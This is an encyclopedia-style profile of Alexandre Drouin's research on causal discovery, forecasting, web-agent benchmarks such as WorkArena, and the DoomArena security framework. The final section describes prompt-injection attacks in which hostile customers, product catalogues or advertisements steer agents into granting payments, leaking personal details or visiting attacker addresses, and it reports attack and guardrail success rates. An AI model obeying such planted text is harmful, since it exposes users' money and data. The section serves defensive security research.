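# Alexandre Drouin on web agents, their benchmarks and their security

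## Drouin's career and his research on causes and forecasts

Alexandre Drouin is a computer scientist who heads Frontier AI Research at ServiceNow, a maker of enterprise software. He is also an adjunct professor at Université Laval and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. He studies programs that support decisions or carry them out. Since 2023, much of his work has dealt with measuring the capability and security of web agents, as well as with the agents themselves, which use a language model to operate a web browser and complete a task. He came to this subject from research on two statistical problems, inferring causes from data and forecasting quantities over time, and he still publishes on both.

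### Career

Drouin earned his degrees at Université Laval in Québec City. His homepage, *Alexandre Drouin*, lists a BSc in 2012, an MSc in 2014 and a PhD in 2019. François Laviolette supervised the doctorate. In his early research, Drouin developed machine-learning algorithms that search large genomic datasets for biomarkers, in this case genetic features that predict a trait. He applied them to antibiotic resistance, a bacterium's ability to survive a drug.

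Drouin worked at Element AI, an AI company in Montréal, before he joined ServiceNow's research group. His ServiceNow staff profile describes a team that studies which capabilities reliable enterprise agents need and which problems, including security, delay their adoption. The profile lists him as Program Chair of the 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

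According to Mila's page on Alexandre Drouin, his main research interest is causal decision-making under uncertainty, with forecasting as a way to predict the long-term effects of actions. Someone deciding whether to act wants to know what the action would change, which is a causal question, and forecasting helps them see what would happen afterwards.

### Finding causes in data

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables influence which others. Take two genes, A and B, whose activity rises and falls together across many cells. Suppose that one of them drives the other and that nothing else drives both. Measurements alone cannot in general settle which is the cause, because any joint distribution of two variables factors in two ways:

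p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

The first form suits "A causes B" and the second suits "B causes A". Both assign the same probability to every observation, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but an experiment can. A biologist who switches gene A off replaces p(a) with a distribution of her own choosing. The activity of gene B then changes if A drives B, but not if B drives A. An experiment that disturbs both genes at once does not reveal the direction.

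With more variables, the task is to find a graph without loops in which an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle et al., 2020) introduced DCDI, a method that searches for this graph using experimental as well as observational data. Philippe Brouillard and Sébastien Lachapelle shared first authorship, and Drouin, then at Element AI, was the last of the five authors.

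DCDI gives each variable its own neural network, which takes the values of the variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and outputs a probability distribution for the variable. A mask sets all other inputs to zero. One version of DCDI uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, for this distribution, and another uses a normalizing flow, a function that can approximate almost any shape. The product of all these distributions is the likelihood of a complete observation.

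Experiments enter through the likelihood. Suppose that one experiment changed variable A and nothing else. DCDI then gives A a second network for that experiment and keeps every other variable's network as it was. The score of a graph G is the best log-likelihood that its networks can reach over all the datasets, minus a penalty λ for each arrow:

score(G) = max Σₖ E[log fₖ(X)] − λ · (number of arrows in G)

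Here fₖ is the model's likelihood for dataset k, and the maximum is over the settings of the networks. The rule about which networks may change lets the score distinguish right arrows from wrong ones. In the two-gene example, suppose A is the true cause and the experiment acts on A. Under the graph A → B, a single network for B given A fits both datasets, because the experiment did not change how B depends on A. Under B → A, gene B has no parents, so DCDI must use the same distribution for B in both datasets. But B's activity shifted in the experiment, so the fit is poor and the score drops.

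The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, which rules out scoring them one by one. DCDI instead assigns every possible arrow a probability and adjusts these probabilities, together with the networks, by gradient descent, a long series of small improvements. To exclude loops, Brouillard and colleagues adopted a constraint that Zheng and colleagues had devised for linear models in 2018:

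tr(e^M) − d = 0

M is the matrix of arrow probabilities among the d variables. Its exponential is a weighted sum of the powers M⁰, M¹, M² and so on. The diagonal of each power adds up the routes of that length from a variable back to itself. If no such route exists, only M⁰ contributes to the exponential's diagonal, which then sums to d. The algorithm raises the penalty for violations in rounds until the violation is at most 10⁻⁸, then keeps the arrows with a probability above one half.

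Brouillard and colleagues proved that, for a small enough λ, the highest-scoring graph is equivalent to the true one, meaning that no data from the same set of experiments could distinguish them. If the experiments include one on each variable separately, the highest-scoring graph is the true one. The proof assumes unlimited data, networks that can represent the true distributions, no feedback loops, and no hidden variable that affects two of the measured ones. It also assumes two technical conditions on the densities.

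It also requires "faithfulness", which roughly means that an intervention produces a detectable change wherever it could have an effect. This can fail, for example, if X₁ is a fair coin and X₂ equals 1 with probability ¼ when X₁ is 0 and ¾ when X₁ is 1. An intervention that swaps the ¼ and the ¾ reverses the mechanism, but X₂ still equals 1 half the time. The theorem is also about the best possible score, which gradient descent may not reach.

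Experiments greatly reduced errors on simulated data. One test used ten linear systems, each with ten variables and about 40 arrows, and counted missing, extra or reversed arrows. The method averaged 26.7 errors from observational data alone. With the same number of samples, most of them from experiments on each variable in turn, the Gaussian version of DCDI averaged 3.3. A control that received the experimental data but ignored which variable each experiment had changed averaged 24.4, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing which variable had changed.

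DCDI did less well on data from real cells. Brouillard and colleagues used 5,846 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human cells, with experiments on five of the molecules, and compared DCDI's output with a 17-arrow network from the biological literature. The two versions of DCDI made 33 and 36 errors, while a graph with no arrows would have made 17. Rival methods made between 18 and 38, and the researchers concluded that none did consistently well. The test is open to doubt because some experts dispute the 17-arrow network, and feedback loops are common in cell signalling.

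In 2025 Brouillard, Drouin and colleagues examined this gap in a review, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*. Karen Sachs, first author of the study that produced the cell data, was a co-author. According to the abstract on Mila's page, they found that current methods often rest on unrealistic assumptions and that researchers test them only on simple synthetic data.

Another 2025 project returned to the problem of finding which of two variables causes the other. Its method, L2D-CD, learns when to rely on a statistical analysis of the data and when to rely on an expert, such as a language model, that judges from a text description of the variables. On a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, it beat both the statistical method and the expert alone.

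### Forecasting several quantities together

A grid operator who serves two towns may have a good demand forecast for each and still not know how much reserve to keep. The operator needs more reserve if the towns tend to peak on the same evenings than if their peaks alternate. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases, so the operator also needs the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of all combinations of demand in the two towns.

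Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados (2022), in *TACTiS*, proposed a neural network for such joint forecasts, and the three shared the work equally. The model builds on a theorem that Sklar proved in 1959:

P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

F₁ is the distribution of the first variable on its own. It turns a value into a rank between 0 and 1, so a demand with a 90% chance of not being exceeded becomes 0.9. C is the copula, a joint distribution over the ranks that fully describes how the variables move together. In the two-town example, F₁ and F₂ describe demand in each town, and C describes whether their peaks coincide.

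TACTiS uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It treats each measurement as a separate item with its own time stamp, so the series do not have to line up in time or share a sampling rate. The same model can forecast or fill gaps, depending on which values the user marks as missing.

The copula is the hard part to learn because each variable's ranks, taken alone, must spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ordinary training does not force a neural network to meet this condition. Drouin and colleagues solved the problem with random orderings of the variables. The network builds the copula one variable at a time. The first variable gets an even spread by construction, and each later one gets a histogram that depends on the ranks so far. The order keeps changing during training, so every variable sometimes comes first. At the optimum, all orders must describe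 the same distribution, so every variable has an even spread. But n variables have n! orders, which is already 3.6 million for ten variables, and one common electricity benchmark involves 8,880. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), with Drouin as one of two joint last authors, removed the orderings in *TACTiS-2*. They proved that fitting everything at once by maximum likelihood has infinitely many optimal solutions with an invalid copula. They therefore trained the model in two stages. The first stage fits each variable's distribution as if all variables were independent, then freezes it. The second fits the copula to the resulting ranks. Because the first stage has already made the ranks evenly distributed, a copula that matches them is valid. The number of quantities to estimate now grows in proportion to the number of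 variables.

TACTiS-2 was moderately more accurate than the original TACTiS and took between a sixth and a little under half of the computation to train. Ashok and colleagues compared eight methods on five real datasets, using a score that compares the forecast distribution of the sum of all series with the actual sum. TACTiS-2 came first on four datasets. On the fifth, road traffic, it scored 0.078, slightly worse than the original's 0.071 (lower is better). It beat TACTiS on all five by likelihood, which is more sensitive to errors in how variables move together. As with TACTiS, the copula is guaranteed to be valid only in the limit of unlimited data and network capacity.

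### Forecasts that depend on text

Both versions of TACTiS work from numbers, but a human forecaster often knows something the numbers do not contain. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a test for forecasting methods that can also use written information. Drouin was one of four core contributors and the last-listed author.

In one task, the method receives past cash withdrawals from an ATM and a text saying that the machine will be inaccessible during a certain period. The right forecast for that period is zero, which can't be inferred from the past values alone. Williams and colleagues edited the real series to match the text. In other tasks, the data is unedited and the text only describes it. For example, a forecaster who learns from the text that a series records solar power can infer that output will fall to zero at night.

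The benchmark has 71 such tasks, drawn mostly from 2,644 public time series in seven fields, from unemployment to fire-department call-outs. Earlier benchmarks used text scraped from the web or generated by language models, with no guarantee that it would help. Williams and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and human reviewers judged the text relevant in 95% of the cases they checked. The scoring rule compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. It gives extra weight to the period the text is about and penalises forecasts that break a stated constraint, such as a maximum value. The team favoured data from after the models' training and altered some of the rest, to limit the risk that a model had memorised the answers.

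The best (lowest) average score was 0.159, from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. It used a simple method called Direct Prompt, in which the language model receives the numbers and the text and produces the forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.274 but had a slightly better average rank across tasks than Llama, which suggests that it usually forecast well and sometimes missed badly. GPT-4o did worst on tasks with causal information, such as a statement that one series does or does not influence another, where it scored 0.858. A Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored 0.429 on the same tasks.

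The prompting method also made a large difference. A mid-sized Qwen model scored 0.290 with Direct Prompt and 1.974 with LLMP, another way of getting forecasts from a language model. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform.

Two follow-ups appeared in 2026. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, which Drouin co-wrote, tests a forecaster named DoubleCast on easy and hard cases, both inside and outside its training domain. It includes examples where the text improved the forecast and others where the text made it worse. The hand-written tasks of 2024 largely excluded the second outcome. *Dr-CiK: A Testbed for Foresight-Driven Agents*, a workshop paper that ServiceNow lists among Drouin's publications, extends the benchmark's name from forecasting models to agents.

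### Agents, web agents and benchmarks

Drouin presents agents as what connects these lines of work. On his homepage, he calls the common theme "automating decision making through reliable enterprise agents". The speaker's biography for his talk *Computer-use agents in the enterprise*, at the 2025 ICML conference, makes the same connection. The lines of work share a purpose more than a technique, since a web agent does not need DCDI or TACTiS to fill in a form. *Context is Key* is closer to the agent research because it is also a benchmark for language models.

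A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a program that carries out the action a language model chooses, then gives the model the result as input for its next choice. A web agent reads and acts on web pages through a browser.

Suppose an employee asks a web agent to order a laptop from the company's online catalogue. At each step the agent receives the request, usually a record of what it has done so far, and a description of the current page. The description can be a screenshot or the page's HTML code, but HTML is long and full of layout detail. Many web agents instead use the accessibility tree, a structured text summary that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. In the tree, a button is a short line with its type and label, and the agent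 software typically adds a number to identify the button.

The language model uses this input to write its next action, such as clicking on element 42 or typing "1" into the quantity field. The browser executes the action, the page changes, and the next step starts from a new description. The run ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches the step limit.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For agents, the usual measure is the task success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. An agent that fills in nine fields correctly but the tenth wrongly normally gets no credit for that task. Scores are comparable only if all agents face the same conditions, so Drouin and his colleagues built BrowserGym, a common environment for web agents, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks. Their later framework, DoomArena,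 tests a security weakness of web agents, which is that anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits can put text into the language model's input.

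## Measuring web agents on office work: BrowserGym, WorkArena and WorkArena++

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Maxime Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of routine office tasks in ServiceNow's software and BrowserGym, the environment in which agents attempt them. Drouin and Gasse shared first authorship. Companies use the ServiceNow platform for IT support, human resources and customer service, and it had over 7,000 corporate customers in 2023. Earlier benchmarks for web agents used toy pages or consumer and public websites such as shops and forums. Enterprise software is harder in some ways, because its makers often put functions ahead of ease of use.

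### BrowserGym

BrowserGym connects an agent to a working browser. At each step, the agent receives the chat with the user, the addresses of the open pages and any error from its last action. It also receives the current page as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. For each numbered element, BrowserGym adds its screen position and whether it is visible and clickable.

The agent's designer decides how much of this to pass to the language model. In ServiceNow, the HTML of a single page is 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) long even after basic cleaning, so Drouin and colleagues used the accessibility tree instead for their WorkArena agents. BrowserGym supplies only the current page, so an agent needs its own memory to use anything from an earlier page.

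Besides clicking and typing, the agent can point to screen coordinates, switch tabs, open a URL or send the user a message. A designer can also let the agent run any Python code, which gives it full control of the browser but is unsafe because the computer executes whatever the model writes.

Four functions define a task. For an order of six laptops from a company catalogue, they would work as follows:

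- `setup()` logs in, creates any records the task needs and opens the starting page.
- `validate()` is the validator. It queries the database for the agent's order and checks the item, the quantity and the options.
- `teardown()` removes what the task left behind.
- `cheat()`, which is optional, places the order with a hand-written browser script.

The script in `cheat()` is a reference solution. It proves that the task is possible and can supply examples for training agents. It also helps maintainers find tasks that stop working after ServiceNow updates its product.

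### WorkArena

WorkArena has 33 tasks. Each is a template that the software fills with different values, such as the contents of a form, producing 19,912 distinct instances in total. The tasks run on real cloud copies of the ServiceNow platform that the company gives developers for free. The instructions state everything the agent needs to know, so the tasks mainly test whether it can operate the interface.

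| Kind of task | Tasks | Instances | What the validator checks | GPT-4o in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list | 6 | 6,000 | The list on the page | 0% |
| Sort a list | 6 | 900 | The list on the page | 10.0% |
| Fill in a form | 5 | 5,000 | The new database record | 40.0% |
| Search the knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | The agent's answer | 80.0% |
| Order from the catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | The order in the database | 77.8% |
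| Read a chart | 4 | 1,862 | The agent's answer | 62.5% |
| Use a menu | 2 | 1,600 | The page reached or the user logged in | 60.0% |

Drouin and colleagues ran ten instances of each task. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 42.7% of them, Meta's Llama 3 (the 70-billion-parameter version) 17.9% and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 6.1%. Adding screenshots did not help GPT-4o, which then scored 41.8%. In a separate run, Llama 3 scored 20.0% when it wrote out its reasoning before each action and 8.5% when it did not.

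All the models scored 0% on filtering lists. Drouin and colleagues attributed the failures on list tasks to an unusual on-screen control that people find fairly simple. To filter a list, the agent must open a hidden menu, add up to five conditions one by one, fill them in and press "Run".

The limit of 15 steps, with one action per step, may also have contributed. For five of the six filtering tasks, the reference solution averaged between 16 and 20 actions, so many instances may have been impossible to complete within the limit. The researchers acknowledged that some tasks might need more than 15 steps, but also warned that their reference solutions weren't necessarily the shortest. GPT-4o's results on the form tasks suggest that shorter solutions often exist. It completed about 20 of 50 form instances, and at most ten of these came from the only form whose reference solution averaged under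 15 actions.

The limit can't explain the whole result. The sixth filtering task, on a list of users, averaged only 12.7 actions, and every model failed that one too. Later models also did much better under the same limit. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 330 instances with 15 steps each. When HTML replaced the accessibility tree, gains on filtering tasks alone added 11.8 percentage points to the model's overall score. That is about 39 more successes, so it must have solved at least 39 of the 60 filtering instances. The zero score in 2024 was therefore due to weak models as well as the tight limit, and perhaps also to showing them only the accessibility tree.

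### WorkArena++

Employees are seldom asked just to sort one list. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), with Drouin as last author, combines the small tasks into 341 longer workflows, such as setting up a new employee's account and laptop, sharing out work among colleagues and choosing investments within a budget. In 52 of the workflows, the request is impossible, and the agent has to recognise and report this.

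Each workflow comes in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. Level 2 (L2) gives the agent explicit steps, while level 3 (L3) gives it a ticket like one an employee would receive. The original WorkArena tasks became level 1 (L1).

One workflow is to delete duplicate expenses. In the L2 version, the user's chat message lists three steps:

1. Open the "Expense Lines" page of the "Cost" application.
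2. Filter the list for entries whose description contains a given tag.
3. Delete the entries with duplicated descriptions, keeping only one.

In the L3 version, the chat message contains only a request to complete the task. The browser shows a ticket that refers to the company's rules for managing expenses, which the agent has to find in the knowledge base. An expense linked to a piece of work, such as an incident report, takes priority over one that is not. If expenses tie on this rule, the agent keeps the oldest. If the dates are also the same, it keeps the most expensive, and if the costs are the same too, it may keep any of them.

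Suppose two entries have the same description and neither is linked to any work. One is for $80 on 3 March and the other is for $400 on 9 March. The agent should delete the $400 entry, because cost only matters when the dates are the same. It must then return to the ticket, mark it "Closed - Complete" and save the change.

Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on 235 task instances at each level, with a limit of 50 steps per task. GPT-4o completed 3.0% of L2 tasks and no L3 tasks. It succeeded only in workflows that mainly require remembering details from the instructions. With screenshots, it completed 3.8% of L2 tasks. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral completed no tasks at either level.

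To check whether the tasks were reasonable, Boisvert and colleagues had 15 volunteers attempt 98 instances, 49 at L2 and 49 at L3. The volunteers succeeded on 93.9%. The researchers reported that GPT-4o scored 2.1% on the same instances, but their breakdown by level shows that 2.1% was its L2 score, equal to one success in 49, and that it scored 0% at L3.

Eleven of the 15 volunteers had worked for ServiceNow, although nearly half of the group were using the product for the first time. They watched a 15-minute video and explored the software for another 15 minutes. They had no limit on actions and could press a button to check whether they had finished, and the organisers reminded them to save their tickets. These advantages probably raised the human score somewhat, but they can't account for a gap of more than 90 percentage points. In L3 tasks, for instance, the agents failed long before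 they had a ticket to save, so the reminder wouldn't have helped them.

The agents' records contained several kinds of error:

- **Missed information.** Agents often failed to open a collapsed menu or a second tab on a form.
- **Invented controls.** They tried to use commands that BrowserGym does not have and buttons that did not exist.
- **False belief in progress.** One agent could not find the field for a cost centre, so it typed the value over a serial number and carried on as if both were right.
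- **Repetition.** Agents sometimes repeated a useless click until they ran out of steps.
- **Misread tickets.** One agent took the details in its ticket for work already done and closed it.

### AgentLab and the comparison across benchmarks

Each web benchmark used to come with its own code, so testing an agent on several meant adapting it to each one. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) brought more of these benchmarks into BrowserGym and added AgentLab, a toolkit for running experiments. Drouin was a core contributor to the paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025.

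AgentLab runs many tasks in parallel, about 20 at a time on a laptop, and restarts those that crash. A viewer called AgentXRay shows what the agent received and did at each step. AgentLab also records software versions and can replay an old run's actions to check whether a website has changed since. Outside teams can submit results to a public leaderboard.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues then compared six models using the same basic agent. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for AssistantBench and WebLINX, which have their own scoring rules.

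| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena L1 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 39.1 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| WorkArena++ L3 | 0.4 | not run | not rerun | not run | not run | not run |
| MiniWoB (toy pages) | 69.8 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| WebArena (copies of public sites) | 36.2 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
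| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 21.0 | not run | 26.7 | not run | not run | 16.9 |
| AssistantBench (research on the open web) | 5.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| WebLINX (recorded human sessions) | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

The main surprise was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.1% on L2, only months after the best agent had scored 3.8%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggested this might be because Anthropic had trained the model to use computers. Claude was level with OpenAI's o1-mini at L1, so testing only single operations would not have revealed the difference between them. GPT-4o had also improved on L2 since the first study. The researchers thought the newer version might reason better, but said its training data might also have included parts of the public benchmarks.

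### How far the gap has closed

Of the 2026 papers, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports the highest WorkArena scores, obtained by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro through BrowserGym.

| Level | Best at launch | Best in the comparison of late 2024 | Best in the 2026 papers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 42.7% (GPT-4o) | 56.7% (o1-mini) | 79.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | not tested |
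| L2 | 3.8% (GPT-4o with screenshots) | 39.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 41.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 93.9% |
| L3 | 0% | 0.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | not tested | 93.9% |

At L2, the gap between the best agent and the volunteers has narrowed from 90 percentage points to 52. Nearly all of that progress came in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is within the margin of error, and the two models were tested on different sets of tasks, 185 for Gemini and 235 for Claude. At L3, the only score above zero is two years old, so it doesn't show what agents can do now.

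Small models have improved as well. Lù and Reddy trained a model with nine billion parameters on 2,322 successful runs by Gemini 3 Pro on websites other than ServiceNow. Its L1 score still rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, which is higher than GPT-4o's in 2024. Its L2 score rose from 2.2% to only 9.7%.

These scores depend on the agent software as well as the model. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of L1 tasks with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML, which made the input about eight times as long. The score of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 46.4% to 27.6% with the same change. Shortening pages suited the models of 2024, but it can lower the scores of stronger ones.

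### WebArena-Pro

A newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what current agents can do. Drouin is one of its 22 authors. It has 300 tasks across 20 web applications, which resemble products such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb and which researchers run on their own machines. About a third of the tasks involve more than one application, and 79 require audio or video.

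WebArena-Pro restores the application to its original state before every task. In the original WebArena of 2023, an agent's changes remained after each task and could interfere with later ones.

Grading is more flexible than in WorkArena. People wrote a list of criteria for each task, and an agent must meet all of them. Code alone grades the criteria that have an unambiguous expected result. For the others, code first checks the application's data or the agent's answer, then the agent's actions. If neither check succeeds, a language model reads the record of the run and decides. This is meant to credit correct solutions that the task's author did not foresee.

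*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites evidence that rule-based checks of web tasks often reject correct work. A language-model judge can recognise more valid solutions but is sometimes wrong itself. ServiceNow took a different approach with WebArena-Verified, a revision of WebArena. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the benchmark has audited tasks and reference answers but keeps fully predictable checks.

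OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 62.3%. On tasks that span several applications, Codex scored 52.1% and Claude Code scored 55.2%. Kerboua and colleagues had removed any task that a language-model agent solved at its first attempt, so these rates probably understate success on ordinary work.

The basic agent from AgentLab did much worse, scoring at most 30.3%. Two models reached that score, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 48.0% in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including how the model received audio and video, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent software. But Lù and Reddy also used AgentLab's basic agent, with an older Gemini model, so a current model in a better agent would probably beat 41.6% on L2.

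### A benchmark from the company that makes the product

Most of the people who built WorkArena and WorkArena++ worked for ServiceNow, and all the tasks take place in ServiceNow's software. The code is open, but researchers need the company's cooperation to run it. The requirements listed in Steel.dev's *Web navigation benchmark*, a third-party directory, include access to ServiceNow systems through a restricted online repository. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that work well on its platform.

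Boisvert and colleagues expected their findings on ServiceNow to carry over to other enterprise software for three reasons. Lists, forms and dashboards are also common in competing products, such as those from Salesforce and SAP. Most of the agents' errors, such as inventing commands or misunderstanding the goal, had little to do with ServiceNow. The tasks also mainly test planning and reasoning, which depend little on the interface.

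They agreed that a benchmark with more kinds of software would be more representative. They had kept to one product because BrowserGym already included WebArena, which covers other sites, and because WorkArena++ users do not have to run their own server. They also proposed a future fourth level that would combine several applications.

This answer is more convincing for L2 and L3 than for L1, where Drouin and colleagues had attributed the worst scores to an unusual ServiceNow control. Lù and Reddy's small model offers some support, since training on other websites improved its performance in ServiceNow. But this transfer into ServiceNow doesn't show how well a WorkArena score predicts performance in SAP. Boisvert and colleagues also found that language models had already learned a lot about ServiceNow, probably from public manuals and forums. They would not have that advantage with a company's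 private software.

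## Testing agents under attack: DoomArena and the backdoor study

Nobody tries to interfere with the agent in WorkArena, but an agent on the open web, or in a company that serves the public, also reads text from people who may want to misuse it.

One way to attack an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what the agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. This can work because a language model has no fully reliable way to tell the user's request from the page text that comes with it. According to Anthropic, browser agents are especially exposed because any page, document or advertisement can carry such text, and because an agent under an attacker's influence can do a lot of damage by filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

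An agent's security depends on the threat model, which specifies which parts of a system an attacker controls and what the attacker wants. An airline's chat assistant has to withstand dishonest customers. An agent that only employees use may not face attacks from its users but may still read hostile web pages. The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. Many companies add a guardrail, a separate model or filter that monitors an agent and stops it if something unsafe is detected.

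### How DoomArena works

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework that adds attacks to existing benchmarks. Drouin was one of its 12 authors, nine of whom worked at ServiceNow, and the paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models. The framework works with BrowserGym and with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. AgentDojo, an earlier framework, also lets researchers vary the attacks, but only on its own tasks.

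The attack gateway is a layer of code that wraps the original test environment and connects it to the attack. It passes the agent's actions to the environment as usual, but inserts the attacker's material into the environment's response before the agent sees it. The material can be fixed text or the output of a second language model that adapts to the conversation. Researchers don't have to rewrite the tasks or the agent, and they can reuse an attack in another environment.

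A short configuration names the hostile component, the attack and the test of success. To change the hostile party from the customer to the product catalogue, a researcher changes these three entries:

| Entry | Hostile customer | Hostile catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Component under the attacker's control | The customer | The product catalogue |
| Attack | Manipulates the agent into granting money or upgrades | Tries to extract the customer's personal details |
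| Test of success | The agent issues the payment | The attacker obtains the details |

The benchmark's own check still decides whether the agent did the user's task, so every run has two results. Boisvert and colleagues define the stealth rate as the share of runs in which both the agent and the attacker succeed. In those runs the user gets what they asked for and has little reason to suspect anything.

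### Attacks on customer-service agents

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent responds by looking up and changing records. Boisvert and colleagues tested the hostile customer on 50 airline tasks and the hostile catalogue on 115 retail tasks, and ran everything three times. They also tested both attackers together in retail. The last two columns show the effect of a guardrail in which GPT-4o judges the conversation. All figures are percentages.

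| Hostile party | Agent's model | Task success, no attack | Task success, attack | Attack success | Attack success with judge | Task success, attack, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (airline) | GPT-4o | 47.3 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Customer (airline) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.0 | 39.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 40.0 |
| Catalogue (retail) | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 39.1 | 34.8 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
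| Catalogue (retail) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 11.3 | 27.2 |
| Both (retail) | GPT-4o | 43.4 | 16.9 | 70.8 | 28.2 | 11.5 |
| Both (retail) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.1 | 12.6 | 39.5 | 20.6 | 3.1 |

These numbers come from the paper's appendix. In the main table, the rows for GPT-4o with the judge repeat GPT-4o mini's figures for the catalogue and combined attacks, which makes the judge look more effective than it was.

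Boisvert and colleagues use Claude's rise from 2.7% to 39.1% to illustrate the value of changing the threat model. They describe both figures as airline results, but the second comes from retail. The attacker's goal and the agent's method of choosing actions also changed, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of a hostile catalogue. Under the same changes, GPT-4o rose only from 29.3% to 34.8%.

The catalogue attack succeeded against Claude in 39.1% of tasks. In nearly half of those (18.0% of all tasks), Claude also completed the customer's request, which made the attack hard to notice.

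The researchers also concluded that attacks often reinforce each other. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 34.8% to 70.8% when the attacks were combined, while Claude's barely changed. GPT-4o's increase seems to support the conclusion, but the exclusion of some trials could alone explain it. The combined rates include only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose. If an agent consults the catalogue in half of its tasks and leaks data in 70% of those, its attack success rate is 35% over all tasks and 70% over the tasks where it met the attack. These rates are close to GPT-4o's and don't require a second attacker.

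The results were also mixed across types of request. Both attacks succeeded together more often when the customer wanted to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer wanted to return a product.

### Attacks on web agents

Boisvert and colleagues ran the browser tests on two parts of WebArena: a Reddit-like forum with 114 tasks and a shop with 192. The user and the site's owner were honest, but an attacker had bought a banner advertisement, a pop-up or both. An attack counted as successful if the agent visited an address the attacker controlled. The agents came from AgentLab and read pages as text.

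| Site | Advertisement | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Task success under attack, GPT-4o | Task success under attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Banner | 80.7% | 60.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Forum | Pop-up | 97.4% | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Forum | Both | 98.2% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop | Banner | 35.4% | 40.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Shop | Pop-up | 92.7% | 42.7% | 0% | 0% |
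| Shop | Both | 92.2% | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |

Without an attack, GPT-4o completed about 21% of the tasks on each site. Claude completed 26.3% on the forum and 24.0% in the shop.

Pop-ups could stop Claude from doing its work even when they failed to lead it to the attacker's address. In the shop, more than half of them failed this way, yet Claude completed no tasks.

Claude's results in the shop are better evidence that attacks reinforce each other. The banner alone succeeded in 40.6% of tasks and the pop-up alone in 42.7%. Even if these were entirely different tasks, the total would be only 83.3%, but the two advertisements together succeeded in 97.4%.

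The paper also concludes that no agent offers the best trade-off between security and task success under every threat model. This is right for the full set of tests, but Claude clearly did better than GPT-4o in some of them. On the forum, Claude completed more tasks and was less vulnerable to all three attacks. In the airline tests it was far more secure, and GPT-4o's small lead in task success was within the margin of error. But Claude was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to the hostile catalogue and to banners in the shop, so a single security score for a model would mislead a company that faces a particular kind of attacker.

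### What the guardrails achieved

The GPT-4o judge cut attack success to 0% for every model and every advertisement on both WebArena sites. When there was no attack, the judge lowered task success only slightly. For example, Claude's task success on the forum fell from 26.3% to 21.9%.

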